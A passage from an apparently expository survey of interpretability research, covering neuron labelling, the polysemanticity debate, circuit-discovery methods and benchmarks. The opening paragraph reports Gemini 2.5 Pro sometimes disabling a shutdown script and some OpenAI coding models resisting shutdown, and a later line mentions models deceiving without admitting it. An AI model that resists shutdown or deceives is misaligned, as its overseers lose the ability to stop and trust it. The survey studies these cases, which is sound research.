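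It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

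Some researchers think such rules would prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the post wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories, least of all within ten years. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, uses objective tasks to check a finding but does not consider them particularly helpful while he is still looking for one.

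*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. Google DeepMind recognises a version of this problem, in which a lie detector could score perfectly by catching a model that writes "I should lie now" but miss one that deceives people without admitting it.

### The defence of complete explanations

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, a researcher on a project called circuit sparsity published a defence of the ambitious goal. The researcher compares understanding a model's mechanisms to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. The researcher also predicts that many pragmatic methods will eventually break, and argues that understanding why a safety method works should help people tell when it will fail on a different kind of model.

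It also argues that ambitious work has made measurable progress. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. The newer project explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. The newer project also uses a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over the model's general training text, which carry no special information about the task.

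These numbers make the comparison look more favourable than it is, because the project trains new models to be easy to interpret, while GPT-2 small was an existing model. Other, randomly chosen neurons in the new models are also much less clear than those in the selected circuits. The researcher acknowledges both points and hopes to work towards an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018. Such a model would partly answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression, because it would itself be simpler. But Google DeepMind sees no sign that this kind of training will become efficient enough for the largest models.

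The defender concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and sees this as a reason to reward rigour even when the results look less impressive. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and asked how the goal differs from the pragmatic one if it is only to answer particular questions more reliably. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of this work, because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems. Google DeepMind also wants some of it to continue, but would judge it by whether its methods succeed on useful tasks where simpler ones fail.

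## Experiments on reading: how well people and models explain neurons

Researchers who want to explain a network completely need a correct description of every neuron or feature in it, and those with more modest aims still need correct descriptions of the few they use. A description implies when a neuron or feature should be active, so researchers can test it by using a program to compare this with the actual activity on new text or images.

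The scores depend heavily on which examples the researchers test and how close a match they require. Both choices matter in a dispute that began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons have one main function. He had earlier helped persuade the field that many neurons are polysemantic.

### How to score a label

The usual method is simulation. A program gives a language model the label and some passages, without the neuron's activations, and the model predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a, the measure Cunningham's team used for its autoencoder features:

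score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages of p and a. A score of 1 means p and a rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means the label is no help. The square of the score is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a label that scores 0.7 accounts for about half.

Detection is a simpler test. A person or model reads the label and a mixture of passages and says which ones activate the neuron.

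Suppose a neuron responds to phrases about when something happens. A language model sees only the three examples that activate the neuron most strongly and labels it "names of months".

| Phrase | Real activation | Activation predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| "in April" | 10 | 10 |
| "last June" | 9 | 10 |
| "by October" | 8 | 10 |
| "on Friday" | 6 | 0 |
| "at noon" | 5 | 0 |
| "next week" | 4 | 0 |
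| "a January calendar" | 0 | 10 |
| "how to spell February" | 0 | 10 |
| "green paint" | 0 | 0 |
| "a wooden table" | 0 | 0 |

The label scores 0.99 if the researchers test it only on the three strongest phrases and the two unrelated ones at the bottom, but 0.31 on all ten phrases. In a detection test on all ten, it gives the right answer for five, which is no better than chance. The label fits the examples it came from, but it misses the weaker responses and predicts some that never occur.

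Simulation and detection both test labels that describe what activates a neuron. A label can also describe what the neuron does to the model's output, and the two descriptions can differ. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to output "John". It is active on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John's. An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name. To test a label for a neuron's effect on the output, researchers switch the neuron off and check whether the model becomes less likely to produce what the label names.

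### People predicting which images excite a unit

Before language models could write labels, researchers in Tübingen measured how well people understood units in image classifiers. They took their methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they see.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and others that did not. They then asked them which of two new photographs would excite the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants who had studied artificial images made by feature visualisation were right 82 per cent of the time. Those who had studied ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline, were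 right 92 per cent of the time.

Both figures are high, but the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a patch covering a different part, and had to say which copy would excite the unit more. This required some idea of what in the picture mattered to the unit. They were right 67 per cent of the time after studying feature visualisations and 66 per cent after studying photographs. People who had seen no examples were right 60 per cent of the time, so the examples added only six or seven percentage points.

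In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first kind of test to nine image models, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. None of the newer models was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1, although some were much larger or had trained on far more images.

### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL

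Image experiments of this kind need many participants, and a language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tried to have a language model do all the reading. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they applied simulation scoring to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, based on passages that strongly activated the neuron, and also made the predictions for the scoring.

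Most labels scored poorly. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, had labels that scored above 0.7, and more than 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8. The researchers also asked people without special training to write labels from the same kind of passages, and these labels scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly.

The comparison suggests that GPT-4's reading ability was only part of the problem. A neuron may also have scored low because the passages were too few or too similar, because the simulating model made poor predictions from a good label, or because the neuron had no short description. The researchers judged the typical neuron to be quite polysemantic, which encouraged work on sparse autoencoders. The result is weak evidence of how well current language models write labels, because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

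### Several labels for one neuron

A single label is bound to fail for a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, therefore let a program write a separate label for each meaning. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate the neuron most and writes broad explanations.
2. GPT-4o splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments".
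3. A clustering program groups the conditions that are close in meaning and keeps one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites that condition up to five times, with eight candidates each time. A smaller model, trained to simulate neurons, scores the candidates, and GPT-4o sees the earlier scores when it writes the next ones.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 200 neurons from each of four layers in three open models. The ranges in the table cover the four layers.

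| Model | Average number of meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10, and most of the gain came within five rounds. The average after rewriting is still about 0.55, which accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in activations. The researchers chose the neurons that were active most often, so the figures may not hold for typical ones. The comparison tests only the rewriting step. The paper shows its labels next to those from an earlier method for a few Llama neurons, but does not compare the two methods' scores.

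The number of meanings is harder to interpret. The earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain American towns, mostly ones with universities, including Rolla in Missouri. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and the names of populated places anywhere. These labels overlap, and another reader could reasonably treat them as a single meaning with one prominent example.

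Clustering can also lose a meaning. GPT-4o's first explanation of another Llama neuron was that it responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute". None of the six final labels mentions calculation, and two of them describe the "#" that begins a comment in code. The number of meanings counted therefore depends on both the neuron and the program that does the splitting and grouping.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

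Cammarata, now at Goodfire, takes the opposite approach and looks for one idea that connects a neuron's apparent meanings. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, proposes that researchers have misread the main evidence for superposition. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis, based on many months of studying neurons in image and language models.

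His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's team, which included Cammarata, had presented it in 2020 as an example of one unit with unrelated meanings. When he looked at the images again for something they might share, he saw a V shape, which fits both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. He told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

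The new label also fits images outside the two original groups. The neuron responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This is a weaker claim than saying that it detects only V shapes. Cammarata reports more than a hundred other InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object.

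He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to respond to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, a network represents features with the same neuron because they seldom occur together, so a reader would find no connection between them.

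Another neuron, in a large language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they fitted the "pr" pattern too.

Cammarata also blames poor tools and the design of early networks. In 2020 almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was interpretable. He finds that with later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, whose participants found newer architectures no easier to read. Those participants had to predict which images would excite a unit, whereas Cammarata judged whether a neuron had a clear meaning. One way to settle this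 would be to run the same prediction experiment on his improved network.

### What the percentages count

To explain a neuron in a language model, Cammarata examines it together with its circuit, proposes an explanation, and has AI agents run many experiments to test it. He used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, whose neurons OpenAI had labelled in 2023, and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning.

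The sampling error is small. For a proportion of 0.7 in a random sample of 500, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.04

or about 4 percentage points either way. If Cammarata judged all 307,200 neurons by the same standard, he could expect to accept between 66 and 74 per cent. The margin does not show whether the standard is a good one. Suppose a stricter judge looked at the same 500 neurons and accepted only half of those he accepted. That judge would report 35 per cent, also with a margin of about 4 points. The two ranges are far apart, and a larger sample would only make each of them narrower. A better check would be for several people to judge the same neurons independently, or for someone to use the labels to predict activations on new text.

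Cammarata's other main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and counts neuron poles. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's strong activations are all positive. Qwen3-32B uses a newer design in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u are read from the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero when g is negative, so g works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream if the activation is positive and subtracts it if negative. The positive and negative sides are called poles, and each can have its own meaning.

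Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the essay at length, including its results. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The 90 per cent figure counts poles rather than neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and even those neurons could have two different jobs, one for each pole. The categories also add up to about 100 per cent without a separate one for poles with two unrelated jobs. Such a pole would have to be counted as "not yet understood", so the audit would treat evidence for superposition as unfinished work.

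### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90

Mowshowitz, who considers the essay good and important work, objects that the new figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. Many readers compared them anyway, as if researchers had gone from understanding almost no neurons to nearly all of them.

The 2023 figure counts neurons for which one short label, written by GPT-4 from a few passages, predicted activations with a correlation above 0.7. A neuron with a single clear meaning would have failed if GPT-4 had described it badly. Cammarata's figures count neurons or poles that he judged to have one main job, even if the description does not predict their weaker activations. The neuron in the invented example would easily pass Cammarata's test once someone had thought of "phrases that say when something happens", though its 2023-style label would have scored 0.31. The 90 per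 cent figure also comes from a different model and uses a different unit of counting. A direct comparison would require running the 2023 scoring program on new labels for the same 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

Nanda mainly objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

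Cammarata uses a generous definition. When a neuron has two or three meanings, he treats them as a group rather than counting them against the neuron, because the network presumably represents them as similar. By that rule, the Rolla neuron has one main function, although NeuronScope counts three meanings. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because someone who uses the neuron to detect Rolla will get false alarms from other towns, whatever their connection to Rolla.

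A flexible reader can also find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic account of the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and points out that Italy makes all of them. A reader who finds this theme after seeing the list has not tested it. If the neuron represents Italian products, it should also respond to Italian shoes and ignore Japanese sports cars. Cammarata's V-shape label has passed some tests of this kind, such as the pool table and the bullet train. The strongest evidence would come from predictions by people who had not helped choose the label.

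Nanda also thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers understand much of what each neuron does, because neurons can act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to check by hand. Cammarata, by contrast, argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than looking for a vague concept such as deception in part of it, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. The percentages are not evidence for either view, because they count neurons one at a time.

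Reactions differed sharply between people inside and outside the field. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. A post that Mowshowitz quotes contrasts such praise from OpenAI staff outside interpretability with the cooler response of interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 autoencoder work. OpenAI may also have had a commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That is a reason to give more weight to the technical evidence than to the praise, though the praise may still be right.

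### The technical follow-up

Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper makes the case more fully but is not an independent check.

Work by Tigges and colleagues addresses the complaint about loose standards. They group the small circuits a neuron takes part in into modes, and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron mainly represents Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". AI agents write the descriptions, which the researchers evaluate by detection, simulation, classification into modes, and synthesising new inputs. These tests require a description to make predictions, whereas someone can judge that a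 neuron has one main job without making any.

The researchers also compare neurons with random directions in the model's activations. If random directions seemed to have a single meaning as often as neurons did, the result would reflect the standard of judgement rather than anything special about neurons. This is a real concern because researchers have found plausible features even in networks that were never trained.

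Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reached a partly similar conclusion by studying neurons' outputs. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model state a fact wrongly, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

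Their 1 per cent and Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent measure different things. Theirs counts single occasions, so it would miss a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole. It also concerns what neurons output, which can change how a neuron is classified. A reader who looked only at what activates the "John" neuron, for example, would call it polysemantic. Still, the result comes from a different laboratory and rests partly on interventions. Together with the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, it gives researchers good reason to look at neurons before they train a second network to replace them.

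## Tests against known answers

Nobody has an independent record of what the neurons in GPT-2 XL do, so a dispute over their labels is hard to settle. Researchers who write a program to search for circuits can sometimes avoid this problem by running it on a network whose circuit they already know, or believe they know, and measuring how much of that circuit it finds.

These programs treat a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, and an edge runs from each node to every later one because they all share the residual stream. If each head's query, key and value count as separate nodes, GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. The programs have to find the few edges that a behaviour depends on.

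### Removing one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. A researcher supplies matched prompts and a threshold τ, and the program does the rest:

1. It starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output.
2. It replaces what flows along one edge with the value from the altered prompt, leaving earlier replacements in place.
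3. It measures how much further the predictions have moved from those of the untouched model.
4. If the extra movement is below τ, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the program restores it.

The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability from the reduced model, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. If τ is 0.05 and removing an edge raises D from 0.10 to 0.12, the program drops the edge because the increase of 0.02 is below τ. The program compares each version with the one before, so small increases can add up, and fifty such removals would raise D by 1.

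ACDC needs one run of the model per edge. A search on the indirect-object task, using a coarser graph that did not split the heads, took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. It found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang's team had traced by hand. Searches that kept many more edges sometimes took several hours. At a much lower threshold, ACDC also found the negative name mover heads, but it returned many heads that are not in the published circuit as well.

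Removing edges one at a time causes a more basic problem when either of two components is enough. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny network that computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where x and y come from two heads and both equal 1. The output is 1. When ACDC sets x to 0, the output is still 1, so it discards that head. When it then sets y to 0, the output falls to 0, so it keeps the other. It reports one head where the network has two, and the order of the search decides which.

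### Estimating every effect from gradients

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the much faster shortcut, which needs only a run on each prompt of a pair and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient at every activation, which is the rate at which the chosen metric changes when that activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two prompts gives an estimate of what a real patch would do:

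estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the activations on the clean and altered prompts, and L is the metric, such as the logit difference. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts, while the estimates take three passes.

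The formula assumes that the metric changes in a straight line from a to a′, an assumption that attention often breaks. Suppose a head puts 99.8 per cent of its attention on one word because the word's score is 6, and the altered prompt would lower that score to −2. If the other scores are fixed so that attention follows the logistic (S-shaped) curve, the attention on that word would fall to 12 per cent, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated drop is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, and the program would rank a crucial component as unimportant.

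Estimates also fail when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, giving −0.999, the estimated total is only 0.001.

Kramár and colleagues reduce both errors. They recompute the attention pattern exactly and use gradients only for what follows, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the results. They use the gradients only to rank the components, then test the highest-ranked ones with real patches.

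In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges. In a small model that writes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the real effects. The method still recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, because the estimates can rank edges usefully even when their sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

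KL divergence is a suitable metric for ACDC, but it makes plain attribution patching useless. The divergence is at its minimum of 0 when the model is unaltered, so every gradient there is 0.

A later version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which can help in cases like the two-head network. At x = y = 1 the output is flat, so the ordinary method gives both heads a score of 0. But as x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each head therefore gets an average of 0.5, and the later version finds both.

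### Circuits that people found earlier

To grade a search, researchers need to know which edges belong to the circuit. The easiest place to find this is a published case report. The search program scores each edge or tries many thresholds, and the usual grade is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random edge scores average about 0.5.

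The published circuits may be wrong. The answer key for the indirect-object task has 1,041 edges because Conmy and colleagues linked every head in one class to every head in a connected class. Wang's team had described the classes but had not tested each of those edges. For the Python task, the original researchers proposed a set of edges but had no software to test it. Strict scoring against their eight-head circuit would have penalised ACDC for leaving out two heads that turned out to be irrelevant to the task and for including another that the researchers later added themselves.

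A circuit can also overlap heavily with the known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an attribution-patching circuit for the indirect-object task that contained at least 90 per cent of the human-found nodes but reproduced none of the model's behaviour. On a task about choosing a later year, a circuit that met the same standard was only 51 per cent faithful. Because missing a single crucial edge can break a circuit, a good test has to run the circuit as well as compare it with the known one.

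### Networks with a circuit built in

A compiler avoids the uncertainty by starting with a known program and producing a transformer that carries it out. Tracr, released in 2023, does this for short programs written in a language called RASP. One such program computes the running share of x's in a list, so for a, x, b, x it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4. In the transformer, a feed-forward sublayer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far. The researcher knows what each part does because the program specifies it.

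Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones, and a method can do well on one kind and badly on the other. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with either activations from an altered input or zeros as replacement values. The AUCs below come from their searches that used KL divergence for the published circuits and a squared-error measure for the compiled ones.

| Answer key | Altered-input activations | Zeros |
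|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Share of x's, compiled | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list, compiled | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Someone who chose the settings on the compiled networks would have picked zeros, which did worse on every trained model.

InterpBench aims for a middle ground between compiled transformers and ordinary trained ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers train a new transformer to follow the structure of one compiled from a program. They swap an activation between two inputs and reward the network for changing its answer as the program would if the matching variable were swapped. They also penalise any contribution from parts outside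 the chosen circuit. The resulting weights and activations resemble those of an ordinary trained network, but the location of the circuit is still known.

The networks are small. In the 84 that Khan and colleagues annotated, the circuits average 1.94 components and have at most 10. The penalty on everything outside the circuit probably also makes these networks tidier than a language model, which isn't trained to keep a task in one place. GPT-2 small, for example, has eight backup heads just for identifying indirect objects.

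### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on one or two tasks, using their own metrics. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a shared test with four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. They deliberately included two tasks that the field had hardly studied. The language models were GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed altered versions, so two teams can't get different results just by choosing different contrasts. A hidden set of prompts makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

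For these four models nobody has a certain answer key, so the benchmark measures what the circuit does. Let m be the average logit difference:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. As with patching scores, 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full match. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer.

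Since a method can return circuits of any size, the program measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. It then computes CPR, the area under the curve of f, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and CMD, the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model. Suppose f is 0.6 for every circuit up to half of the edges and 1.2 for nearly all larger ones. CPR is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9. CMD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, where the second term is the error from f exceeding 1.

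Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known indirect-object circuit, following InterpBench's approach. The table gives the AUC for that model (higher is better) and the CMD for three other cases (lower is better).

| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect objects, Qwen (CMD) | Hard science questions, Llama (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
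| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patch of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Gradients averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Mask over edges, learned by training | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
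| Attribution patching on whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Averaging gradients between inputs did best overall. Actually patching every edge, which the faster methods only approximate, surprisingly did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this slow method, which may explain part of the result. The method also tests each edge alone, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many at once. Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC, which takes earlier removals into account.

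The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might use, such as adding digit by digit and carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If a program replaces that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm gives 32. The program then swaps the features that supposedly hold the carry in the language model and checks whether the model also answers 32.

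The best method learned its directions from the proposed algorithm. For the position of the right option in the colour questions, it matched the algorithm in 77 per cent of swaps on Gemma, averaged over layers. Selecting raw entries from the residual stream gave 63 per cent, and selecting sparse autoencoder features gave 51 per cent. Mueller and colleagues call the raw entries neurons, but these are different from the feed-forward neurons that Cammarata and Arora's team studied, so the result doesn't bear directly on that dispute.

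No method found the carry in Gemma, and the evidence for it in Llama was weak. Either the methods failed or the models don't carry ones. The proposed algorithm is a guess, so this track has a known answer only where some method succeeds.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports gains in finding circuits from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. In the other track, nonlinear ways of reading activations helped substantially. A more flexible method can also fit the proposed algorithm more easily, so a higher score may be weaker evidence of how the model itself uses the information.

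### How hard the search is in principle

All these methods take shortcuts because nobody could test every possible circuit. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is either in the circuit or out, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion tests per second. If circuits are defined by edges instead of heads, the number of possible circuits has more than 9,900 digits.

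A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a search is hard. A list of 144 names has more than 10²⁴⁹ possible orders, and a computer can sort it at once. The difficulty with circuits comes from the way components combine. Suppose that a model needs four pieces of information and that five heads supply them as follows:

| Head | Supplies |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
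| D | 2 |
| E | 4 |

The smallest sufficient circuit is A and B. A program that tries removing the heads in alphabetical order drops A, because C and D together do what A does, and then drops B, because C and E together do what B does. It ends with C, D and E. This circuit is minimal, meaning that no head can be removed from it, but it isn't the smallest. Both circuits fit the behaviour equally well. Finding the smallest sufficient set of heads is a classic problem called set cover. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case efficiently, and most believe none exists.

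Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to compute circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention. They proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Many remain intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and many are also hard to approximate. They found efficient methods for some more modest questions.

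A proof of this kind rules out a fast method that succeeds on every possible network, including networks designed to make it fail. Trained models may be much easier, and researchers may accept a circuit that is somewhat larger than necessary. The low CMD scores on indirect objects show that fast methods can find small circuits that work well, but not that those circuits are the smallest or the only ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks firmer assurance through automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

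### Models without an answer key

A method's score on a known circuit is some evidence of how well it will work on a large model, but the scores transfer poorly. Averaging gradients between activations was the best method on the trained-in circuit, with an AUC of 0.81. On the hard science questions in Llama, its CMD, where lower is better, was 0.37, about twice that of plain attribution patching. The largest model in the original benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, is also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

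These circuit tests also check only whether a circuit has been located correctly, not whether an explanation of its parts is right. In one early use of ACDC, researchers studied how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC returned a path from the name through the word "is". The researchers had no known circuit to compare this with, so they examined an ordinary run of the model and confirmed that the heads on the path attended to the name and to "is", as the path implied. This check could not show whether ACDC had missed another path.

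Kramár and colleagues offer a way to look for missed components. A program sets aside the components that the estimates rank highest, then patches random groups of the rest. If each group contains about half of the rest, chosen independently, the chance that 20 groups all miss a single component with a large effect is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Two components that back each other up affect the output only when both are in the same group, so the chance of missing the pair is (3/4)²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Both figures hold only if nothing else in the group hides the effect, and only for the prompts tested.

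## Control experiments and replications

A feature or circuit can score well on the usual tests without describing anything the model learned. Researchers check for this by running the same method where there should be nothing to find, repeating it with an arbitrary choice changed, or comparing it with a simpler method. Several widely used measures have done badly on these checks.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

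Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

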